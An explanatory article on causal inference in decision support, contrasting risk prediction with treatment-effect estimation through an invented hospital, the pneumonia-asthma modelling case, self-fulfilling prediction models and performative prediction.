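# Predicting outcomes versus estimating the effect of acting on a recommendation

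## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of an action?

Predicting an outcome means using the facts of a case to work out how it will probably end. Estimating the effect of an action means working out how much the outcome would change if someone took that action rather than another. Both tasks start from the same records, can use the same software, and produce a number for each person, so it is easy to ask for one and get the other.

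Suppose a hospital records each patient's condition on arrival, what the staff did, and whether the patient died. A model fitted to these records predicts a new patient's risk of death as roughly the death rate among similar past patients. That rate reflects the care the staff chose for those patients. A doctor deciding whether to send the new patient home wants to know what would happen at home and what would happen on the ward. If similar patients nearly always went to the ward, the records contain almost no evidence about what would happen at home.

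Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, call the two tasks prediction and counterfactual prediction, where "counterfactual" means how things would be if the world had been different. In their example, a previous hospital stay predicts death among patients with heart failure, but nobody concludes that hospitals should stop admitting people, because everyone knows why sick people go to hospital. This kind of mistake is much harder to spot in a model with hundreds of inputs. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) makes the same distinction using a diabetes score, which can identify people at high risk but not which treatment plan would suit them.

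Many institutions use predictions to choose actions. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the models that courts, hospitals and schools use to make predictions about individuals. They find that designers and users focus on predictive accuracy, while evidence that the models improve people's outcomes is limited or inconsistent.

### Potential outcomes

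The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who devised it for randomised experiments in 1923. Donald Rubin later extended it to non-randomised data. A *treatment* is any action someone might take on a case, such as giving a drug, making a phone call, granting a loan or following a piece of advice. We write A = 1 if the case got the treatment and A = 0 if it did not. The *potential outcome* Y(a) is the outcome the case would have if someone took action a. With two options, each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). When the outcome is death, Y(a) is 1 if the case would die and 0 if it would survive.

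*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates the effect of an action with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart and dies five days later. Suppose we know by divine revelation that he would have lived without it. He dies with the transplant (Y(1) = 1) and would have lived without it (Y(0) = 0), so the transplant caused his death. Hera also receives a new heart, but she would have survived either way, so the transplant had no effect on her survival. Without divine revelation, we couldn't know these effects, because a record contains only the potential outcome for the action taken and the other can never be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

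One can hope to estimate only an average effect. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the average outcomes of the same kind of case under two actions. For cases with features x, it is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where E means "the average of" and the bar means "among cases with". When the outcome is bad and the treatment makes it rarer, the effect is negative, and its size is the *benefit*. Marketers call the effect on a given kind of customer *uplift*.

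A treatment can affect individuals even when its average effect is zero. In Zeus's family of twenty, ten people would die if everyone got a transplant, and the same number would die if nobody did. The average effect is therefore zero, but the transplant would kill six people and save six others.

*Observed risk*, E[Y | X = x], is the average outcome of past cases with features x under whatever treatment they received. *Risk under a stated option*, E[Y(a) | X = x], is the average outcome those cases would have had if they had all received action a. When a is "no treatment", this is *untreated risk*. Ordinary predictive modelling estimates observed risk, which *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes as risk "under current care".

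### An invented hospital

The examples throughout use a hypothetical hospital, with made-up figures that follow the pattern of a real pneumonia study. The hospital has 20,000 pneumonia patients, 2,000 of whom have asthma. Staff can give each patient intensive care (the treatment) or ordinary care ("untreated"). In the past, they chose based only on asthma, giving intensive care to 95% of patients who had it and 10% of those who did not. These shares are values of the *propensity*, e(x), which is the fraction of past cases with features x that got the treatment.

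| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Risk of death under ordinary care | 25% | 12% |
| Risk of death under intensive care | 6% | 8% |
| Benefit of intensive care | 19 points | 4 points |
| Propensity | 95% | 10% |
| Observed risk | 6.95% | 11.6% |

A predictive model would output the last row, which is exactly right for these records. About 7% of the asthma patients died, compared with nearly 12% of the others. But someone who used that row to decide who needs help would put the asthma patients last, even though they stand to gain almost five times as much from intensive care.

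The benefit row shows the net effect on each group of patients. Among 100 asthma patients, intensive care means 19 fewer deaths, but it could do this by saving 19 and harming nobody, or by saving 25 and killing 6 who would otherwise have lived. We couldn't tell which from this hospital's records, however many we had.

### What observed risk is made of

A short piece of algebra shows where the 6.95% comes from. The recorded outcome Y is Y(1) for a treated case and Y(0) for an untreated one. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, write this in a single line (with T for the treatment):

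Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0)

Collecting the terms in A gives

Y = Y(0) + A·(Y(1) − Y(0))

Now take the average over all cases with features x. The last term is zero for every untreated case, and for a treated case it is the effect of the treatment on that case. Its average is therefore the share of cases treated times the average effect among them:

E[Y | x] = E[Y(0) | x] + e(x) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1, x]

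A group's observed risk is its untreated risk plus the share of patients treated times the treatment's effect on risk. In the hypothetical hospital, that is 25 + 0.95 × (−19) = 6.95 for the asthma patients and 12 + 0.10 × (−4) = 11.6 for the others.

The propensity in that formula depends on the staff's decisions. If they had given intensive care to half of the asthma patients, the observed risk for asthma patients would have been 15.5%, with no change in the disease or in how intensive care affects it. If the other group's risk stays at 11.6%, asthma patients look safer than that group once more than about 71% of them get intensive care. Above that share, giving intensive care to more asthma patients lowers their predicted risk further, even though they need the care just as much.

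Observed and untreated risk are equal when nobody with features x got the treatment, or when the treatment had no average effect on those who got it. Otherwise, an effective treatment makes observed risk lower than untreated risk. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, give the example of QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers studied people who were not on statins at the start and ignored any statins they began later. A doctor who reads the score as the risk of going without statins will underestimate that risk and may prescribe statins too rarely. Coston and her co-authors describe the same danger in child welfare, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A model of observed risk underestimates the risk of not investigating in exactly the kinds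 of cases where past investigations helped.

The opposite error can also occur when an institution adopts a helpful measure after the period its records cover, because the risks observed in those records are too high for the new conditions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing term for these, "zombie predictions", and gives the example of American courts that have since reformed bail.

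### Getting the risk under each option out of records

In the invented hospital, splitting the records by treatment and comparing death rates slightly underestimates the average benefit of intensive care. Of the 3,700 patients in intensive care, 258 died (7.0%), as did 1,969 of the 16,300 in ordinary care (12.1%), a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The true average benefit across all 20,000 patients is 5.5 points.

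The estimate is off because asthma influenced both who got intensive care and who was likely to die. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause of treatment and outcome makes treated and untreated cases differ for reasons other than the treatment. It can cause errors much larger than half a point. Hernán and Robins imagine an aspirin that halves the risk of death, while the people who take it die one and a half times as often as those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients at high risk. They remark that a physician who stopped prescribing aspirin because of those figures would face a malpractice suit.

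The same pattern appears in PREDICT, a real model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. Its inputs include blood-pressure medication. For one profile of a woman who smokes and takes the medication, van Geloven and colleagues report a predicted five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but that is not a reason for her to stop taking it. The most likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led to both the prescriptions and the heart disease. So a model that includes a treatment as an input does not necessarily estimate that treatment's effect.

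The usual remedy is to compare people who were similar before treatment. In Zeus's family, 7 of the 13 people who got a transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who didn't get one. Transplants look harmful in this comparison because the surgeons favoured relatives in critical condition. Among those in critical condition, the same proportion died with a transplant (6 of 9) as without (2 of 3). Among the rest, 1 of 4 died with a transplant and 1 of 4 without. Comparing within each group therefore gives the true average effect, which is zero.

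Such a comparison gives the right answer under three conditions. *Consistency* requires that the recorded outcome of a case that got action a is its Y(a). This fails if "intensive care" covers several different things, or if one patient's treatment changes another's outcome. If the invented hospital's ward became so crowded that care suffered, 6% would no longer be the risk under intensive care in general.

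*No unmeasured confounding* requires that, among cases with the same recorded features, who got the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Random assignment ensures this. In the invented hospital it holds because the staff based treatment only on asthma, which is in the records. In ordinary data it is an assumption that no test can confirm, because a test would need the value of Y(a) for people who did not get a. Adjusting for more recorded features does not always help. Hernán, Hsu and Healy discuss smoking in pregnancy, where adjusting for birthweight makes smoking look protective among small babies, because smoking affects birthweight. Choosing what to adjust for requires causal knowledge from outside the data.

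The third condition, *positivity*, requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each option. Analysts can at least partly check this by counting how many cases of each kind received each option. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) warns that positivity may often fail in data assembled for prediction, because nobody collecting it asked who was eligible for the treatment. The invented hospital narrowly meets the condition, with only 100 asthma patients given ordinary care. Of these, 25 died. The case for putting asthma patients first depends on those 100 people, and in a sample that small, chance alone could easily move the death rate by four percentage points. If the staff had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the records would contain no data on how asthma patients do with ordinary care.

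Under the three conditions,

E[Y(a) | x] = E[Y(a) | A = a, x] = E[Y | A = a, x]

The first equality follows from no unmeasured confounding and the second from consistency, while positivity ensures that there are cases to average on the right-hand side. The risk under an option is therefore the death rate among similar patients who got that option. No unmeasured confounding also simplifies the formula for observed risk. *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R and Python code* (2020) explains that, under this assumption, treated and untreated cases with the same features have the same average potential outcomes, so the effect among the treated is the effect among everyone with those features. Estimation methods differ mainly in how they handle cases where x is a long list of features and no two patients match.

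### Three ways to use the same 3,700 places

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each kind of case, and its *value* is the average outcome if people follow the rule. Past practice at the invented hospital was a policy that used 3,700 intensive places. With the number of places fixed, the hospital could consider two other policies, one that fills them in order of observed risk and one that fills them in order of benefit.

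| Policy | Places for asthma patients | Places for others | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 1,900 | 1,800 | 139 | 2,088 | 2,227 |
| By observed risk | 0 | 3,700 | 500 | 2,012 | 2,512 |
| By benefit | 2,000 | 1,700 | 120 | 2,092 | 2,212 |

Filling intensive care places by observed risk leads to 285 more deaths than letting the staff allocate them as before. Every place goes to a patient without asthma, whose risk it lowers by only 4 percentage points, while the asthma patients face the 25% risk they have without intensive care. Filling the places by benefit saves 15 lives compared with past practice, a small gain because the staff were already close to the best possible allocation. A hospital that had been allocating places less well could gain more from a good estimate of effects. But where experienced people have been making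 sensible choices, the harm from a bad rule can easily exceed the benefit of a good one.

The result depends on the order in which patients are ranked. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) makes the general point that choosing well requires ranking the options correctly but does not strictly require accurate estimates of each effect. In the invented hospital, untreated risk is 25% for asthma patients and 12% for the rest, so ranking by untreated risk puts the asthma patients first and leads to the same 2,212 deaths as ranking by benefit.

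That agreement depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose intensive care lowered the asthma patients' risk only from 25% to 23%. They would still rank first by untreated risk, but their risk would fall by 2 percentage points, compared with 4 for the others, and putting them first would result in 40 more deaths than putting the others first. Liu and colleagues note that an institution may still prefer to serve the people in greatest danger, as a matter of need or desert. They ask that it make this choice openly, since it can reduce the total benefit.

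All these totals depend on the assumption that staff follow the policy, which may not hold. Liu and her co-authors mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each job-seeker, based on estimated effects. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Issuing a recommendation and carrying it out are different actions with different effects. Here, "the effect of acting on a recommendation" means the effect of carrying it out, unless otherwise stated.

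## What happened in the pneumonia study, and what does it show?

The pattern in the invented hospital comes from the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, a collaboration between doctors and machine-learning researchers in Pittsburgh in the 1990s. American hospitals were admitting more than 900,000 people a year with pneumonia, and the team wanted to identify those who could safely stay at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the tool they had in mind. A doctor who was unsure whether to admit a patient would enter a few findings and get a prediction of whether home treatment was safe.

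The asthma story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a paper published twenty years later by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. According to the paper, the team trained several kinds of model to predict death from pneumonia, and neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced if-then rules that people could read, and one of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The paper's explanation is that asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, which was effective enough that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to choose whom to send home would deny asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

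The team reasoned that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it for asthma, but nobody could read the network to find out what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also got aggressive treatment and also looked safe. So the team kept the network out of a planned clinical trial and went ahead with models they could read, such as logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. They did this even though, on one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5.)

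### What the original papers document

Three papers from the project support parts of this story, but none includes the asthma rule. The sample rules in Ambrosino and colleagues concern age, blood oxygen and blood pressure. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) list asthma among their variables. They also remark that it is hard to inspect a neural network or add medical knowledge to it, but they do not connect this to asthma. The account of the decision about the trial therefore comes from the recollection of Caruana and his co-authors. They say that asthma patients usually went to intensive care, but give no figures or citation. The explanation that intensive care caused the low death rate is an inference.

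The two AUC figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. That study used a different dataset and predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as death. Comparing only these two scores also makes readable models look worse than they were. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 cases but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The rule learner, which people could also read, scored 0.851, and its difference from the network was not statistically significant.

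The choice of method mattered even less on the larger dataset, which Caruana and colleagues later re-analysed. The 1997 study compared eight models by using each to select the patients most likely to survive, then counting how many of those patients died. Across the range tested, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, so leaving out the neural network reduced accuracy little.

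### Nobody in the main dataset went home

The larger dataset covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, all of them inpatients. The tool was supposed to help choose between home and hospital, but the records contain no outcomes for patients treated at home, with or without asthma, so positivity fails for the whole population.

Ambrosino and colleagues renamed their two predictions from "outpatient" and "admit" to "low risk" and "high risk" because the data supported nothing more. They warned that using the model to decide admissions assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues made the same assumption in 1997 and called it a pragmatic necessity, since randomly assigning seriously ill people to home treatment would be unethical.

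The asthma story is an example of that assumption failing, but the treatment in the story is intensive care, while the decision is about admission. If the records had shown who went to intensive care, analysts could have tried to compare it with an ordinary ward, provided that enough asthma patients had gone to each. That comparison would not have directly shown the effect of sending patients home. None of the 46 listed features records treatment, but some may reflect its early effects, because the database kept each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding on admission has only the earliest findings.

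The 2005 study did include people treated at home. Its 2,287 patients came from five institutions, and the 1997 paper had announced a plan to use this data to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment. The 2005 network instead learned to predict the place of treatment as a side task during training, which can improve the main prediction. It did not take the place as an input, so it still estimated observed risk.

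Cooper and colleagues then estimated what would happen if hospitals followed the network's recommendations. Among 686 test patients, doctors had treated 280 at home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network recommended home treatment for 394, of whom 5 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. However, 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done equally well at home. If so, more patients could be treated at home without extra harm, and they projected that this would save about $1.5 billion a year.

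The paper's other figures imply that 3 of those 132 patients had a dire outcome (2.3%), compared with 2 of the 262 whom both the doctors and the network would have treated at home (0.8%). The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the doctors had been admitting sicker people for reasons the network did not account for. The patients whose treatment would change are also the ones whose outcome under the new treatment is unknown.

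### How the 2015 model displays asthma

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients, of whom 10.86% had died, with a type of model designed to be both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. The model works with their logarithm, so adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each fⱼ is a curve that the model learns from the data, and a reader can see on a graph where it raises or lowers risk. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, and its AUC is 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

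Asthma has only two values, so its graph is simple: patients who have it get a lower score. The researchers suggest deleting the term, which sets its contribution to zero, or having an expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the score. Chronic lung disease and chest pain also lower predicted risk, and patients with them may get earlier or more aggressive care, so the researchers suspect that these terms have the same problem and propose investigating them before editing them.

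These graphs are easy to read but harder to interpret. One of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has, and the 1997 list of variables shows that asthma and chronic lung disease both count towards it. If a patient's only other illness is asthma, the asthma term lowers their score and the disease count raises it. The asthma graph therefore shows only part of asthma's contribution to the score, and deleting it leaves the other part in place. The chest pain feature is also hard to interpret. The 1997 paper describes the pain as "pleuritic", meaning a sharp pain on breathing, which pneumonia itself can cause, so it doesn't necessarily indicate an old heart problem that made doctors more careful.

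### Does asthma make pneumonia more deadly?

Caruana and colleagues write that asthma patients have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. This is plausible, but later studies of treated patients do not show asthma raising the risk of death. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over twelve years. The 139 with asthma had outcomes similar to everyone else's, but they were younger, with an average age of 57 rather than 66. If the asthma patients in the 1990s data were also younger, age alone could have produced the rule that asthma means lower risk, since the rule as reported has no condition besides asthma. The 2015 model includes age and still gives asthma a negative term, so age is probably not the whole explanation.

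Research on related illnesses also suggests lower mortality among patients with asthma. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pools seven studies of 10,136 COVID-19 inpatients. The odds of death with asthma were 0.87 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10), so the data fit either a modest benefit or a slight harm. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of these patients were in intensive care, so unequal access to it can't explain the gap, but doctors might admit asthma patients when they are less ill.

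It is also unclear how often asthma patients go to intensive care. The best available figures are again from COVID-19. *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* includes eleven studies that report intensive care admissions. Asthma patients were admitted more often than other patients in eight of these studies, but no study reported admitting more than about 30% of them. Practice may have been very different in the late 1980s, or for pneumonia.

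There is even less evidence for the suspicion about chronic lung disease. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia* reports that, in hospital data from Missouri, 16.5% of pneumonia patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease died, compared with 18.6% of those without it. The difference is in the same direction as the 2015 term, but the figures are not adjusted for age or anything else, and they don't show whether better care or milder pneumonia explains it.

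None of these studies refutes the story, because they all measure observed risk too. Asthma patients could die at ordinary rates when treated in hospital and at much higher rates if sent home. But the low death rate in the 1990s data has several possible explanations, including better care, younger patients, and doctors admitting asthma patients with milder pneumonia. The right correction depends on which explanation is true. If care was saving these patients, using the model to send them home could kill some of them. If they were never at unusual risk, raising the model's asthma term would put some of them in hospital unnecessarily, and Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous for low-risk patients.

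### Four repairs

Besides editing the readable model, Caruana and colleagues mention three ways to repair the neural network. All four methods can stop a model from recommending sending a patient home *because* the patient has asthma, but none estimates what would happen to the patient there.

A model retrained without asthma patients scores a new asthma patient like anyone else with the same findings. The retraining protects asthma patients only if the hospital also stops using the model for them and leaves decisions about their care to doctors.

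Removing the asthma feature has much the same result, except that the asthma patients' low death rate stays in the data and slightly lowers the predictions for everyone. Related features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, can also partly replace the missing feature because they help identify who has asthma.

The oddest repair is to relabel every asthma patient as having died. This would get them admitted, but the model's output would no longer be the probability of any real outcome. The authors acknowledge that this confuses care with death. In the invented hospital, asthma patients' risk under ordinary care is 25%. The model would predict 100% for them after relabelling, 11.6% if trained without them, and 11.1% if trained without the asthma feature.

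Editing the term is the best of the four approaches if an expert has some of the missing knowledge. The data can't provide the right weight. In the invented hospital, a model of observed risk would give asthma a weight of −0.56 on the log-odds scale. The correct weight is +0.89 for risk under ordinary care and −0.31 for risk under intensive care. Flipping the model's sign would make it right for ordinary care but wrong for intensive care, so a doctor can't use a single weight to predict what each option would do.

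### What reading the model can catch

The pneumonia study partly supports the usual lesson drawn from it, that hospitals should use models people can understand. The team noticed a pattern that could have hurt people by reading one of the model's rules. Checking predictions against the test data would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Using a readable model reduced accuracy very little on the main dataset. A table of deaths by asthma status would also have revealed the pattern, but someone would have had to think of making it, whereas a readable model shows every term.

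People notice terms that surprise them. Asthma stood out because its sign looked wrong. The cancer term raises predicted risk, as everyone expects, so nobody proposes to edit it. But if cancer patients also got more intensive care, the term would understate their risk without that care, and people couldn't tell from the graph because the sign would still look right.

Treatment decisions may also affect other terms in the model. Predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Predicted risk is lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. The researchers say that their model shows correlations and that adding causal analysis would be very useful but difficult.

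In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a better test, which was to randomly give some doctors access to the tool and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This would not require sending anyone home at random. The 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial of 1,743 patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced hospital resource use without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial measures the effect of giving doctors the prediction, including when they overrule it. A doctor who knows that asthma patients need intensive care can ignore a low risk score, so a tool may do well in a trial and still be dangerous in a hospital that follows it automatically.

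## When does an accurate risk model make decisions worse?

A risk model makes decisions worse when people use it to take an effective treatment away from patients who need it, or to give patients a treatment that harms them. A model that is accurate on past records can still lead to either mistake, and it may even look more accurate afterwards. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens.

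"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" uses as its main example a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited and still treats those who did not.

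In a made-up example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them live at least six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% live that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. If patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting it, 20 more of every 100 of them die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

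### Why the AUC can rise

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study policies that treat everyone whose predicted probability of an outcome, whether good (like survival) or bad (like a heart attack), is above some threshold. They call a model *harmful* if some group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once the policy is in use.

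They assume that patients differ in only one yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the new policy treats only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. A model then has only two possible scores, and van Amsterdam and colleagues show that its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of patients with the outcome who got the higher score, and the share of patients without it who got the lower score. Rearranging gives

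AUC = ½ + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2q(1 − q)

Here p is the share of patients with the higher score, μ₁ and μ₂ are the frequencies of the outcome in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and q is its frequency overall. Under the assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises exactly when the gap μ₁ − μ₂ widens. The gap can widen because the group with the better outlook improves or because the other group gets worse.

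The model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and never self-fulfilling if it makes the outcome less likely in both. The model is harmful exactly when the new policy withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it. So if a hospital used to give everyone a treatment that helps them all, and now reserves it for patients with the best predicted outcomes, the model always does harm and its AUC never falls. These results hold however well the model performed on past data, so a good score in a validation study doesn't rule out harm.

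Under the same assumptions, anyone who knows the old policy, the new one and the direction of the change in AUC can work out whether the model did harm:

| New policy treats | Old policy | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with the worst outlook | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
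| Patients with the worst outlook | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The researchers offer this as a way to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper evaluation. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

Harmful self-fulfilling models don't appear to need unusual conditions. In simulations that varied how strongly the feature and the treatment affected the outcome, and how much the treatment's effect differed between the two groups, harmful models with a steady or rising AUC appeared even when treatment effects weren't extreme and didn't differ much between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. This makes the problem plausible in ordinary medicine, but simulations can't show how often it occurs in real hospitals.

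### Harm that monitoring would catch

In the invented hospital, using the model to allocate intensive care would lower the model's AUC. Suppose the hospital gives intensive care to all patients without asthma, because their observed risk is higher, and to none with asthma. The risk of death becomes 25% for patients with asthma and 8% for the others. The model predicted 6.95% and 11.6%, so it now ranks the two groups in the wrong order, and its AUC falls from 0.52 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. If the hospital had only the original 3,700 intensive care places, the AUC would fall to 0.44.

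The radiotherapy policy hurts people who were already expected to do badly, so their deaths match the model's predictions. Anyone monitoring the model would notice the harm from the asthma policy, because the people who die were expected to do well.

The asthma example breaks one of the assumptions behind the table because staff had been treating some patients in both groups, so treatment changes for both groups at once. Deaths among asthma patients rise from 139 to 500, but total deaths fall from 2,227 to 1,940 because all 18,000 patients without asthma now receive intensive care. Under van Amsterdam and colleagues' assumptions, treatment changes for only one group, so a model that harms that group also makes outcomes worse on average. That doesn't hold here, so the table is not a reliable guide in this case.

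Most real hospitals are more like the invented one, with many features and treatment that varies between patients, and the researchers leave those cases to future work. Their basic warning holds without the assumptions, because one example is enough to prove that a harmful model can keep a good AUC.

### A helpful model can look worse

The opposite error is to withdraw a model that is helping patients. Suppose the invented hospital had never given anyone intensive care. A model fitted to its records would correctly predict a 25% risk of death for asthma patients and 12% for the others. If the hospital then sent all 2,000 asthma patients to intensive care, their risk would fall to 6%, and 120 of them would die instead of 500. The AUC would fall from 0.55 to 0.47, because the patients with the highest predicted risk would now be the least likely to die.

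Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this "beneficial self-defeating". They cite earlier researchers who noticed that using a model can degrade its performance, including Lenert, Matheny and Walsh in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019).

In both versions of the invented hospital, the AUC drops below 0.5, but 361 more asthma patients die in one and 380 fewer die in the other. Someone who saw only the AUC couldn't tell which had happened. They would also need to know how treatment and deaths had changed in each group.

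### A model that stays calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past records and is still calibrated after deployment, using it has not changed the outcome for any group, so stable calibration is not a sign that the model is helping.

The proof follows from the formula that splits observed risk into untreated risk and the contribution of treatment. If the model changes who gets treated, a group's observed risk changes by

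(new share treated − old share treated) × effect of treatment

If the predictions were right both before and after, this product must be zero, so either the group gets the same treatment as before or the treatment makes no difference to it.

This argument requires each kind of patient to have a different score. Real models give the same score to many kinds of patient, so harm to some could cancel out benefit to others. A weaker conclusion still holds. If the model is calibrated both before and after it is put into use, the average outcome at each score stays the same. If the mix of patients also stays the same, so does the total number of deaths.

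The researchers conclude that such a model is not useful for making decisions, which goes slightly too far because their theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. In their example, radiotherapy has no effect on the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours. A model that led the centre to stop treating only those patients would stay calibrated and spare them the side effects.

### Retraining on the results of past predictions

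When a model's accuracy declines, developers usually retrain it on recent records. If people have been acting on the model's predictions, those records reflect its influence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when they affect the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a loan applicant a high interest rate because a model predicts a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

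Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its prediction error on a case Z. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of the available models. A *performatively stable* model predicts the data that result from its own use at least as well as any other available model would. Retraining it on those data gives the same model again.

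Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the forecast probability of heads is ½ + θ, and the actual probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when no forecast influences it, so the first model forecasts 70%. That forecast raises the actual probability to 74%. Retraining then gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the probability to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual probability both converge to 75%. This is the stable model, with θ = μ/(1 − ε).

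The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) and forecasts about an 83% chance of heads, but the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 versus 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast moves the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and the data don't change too much when the model changes slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, all stable and optimal models are close together.

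A policy with a cut-off easily breaks the condition about small changes, because a slight change in scores can change the treatment of a whole group. Suppose the invented hospital has 2,000 intensive care places and each year gives them to whichever group had the higher death rate the year before. When the asthma patients get the places, their death rate drops to 6%, so the next year the places go to the others. The asthma patients' death rate then rises back to 25%, so they get the places again. Total deaths alternate between 2,280 and 2,580 for as long as the hospital keeps retraining.

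Retraining can also leave a bad policy in place. At the cancer centre, new records show that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, compared with 20% of those with fast-growing tumours. The retrained model ranks the patients in the same order as before, so the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would help, those with fast-growing tumours. The model's predictions match each new batch of records, but those records contain no evidence that radiotherapy works because nobody with a fast-growing tumour gets it any more.

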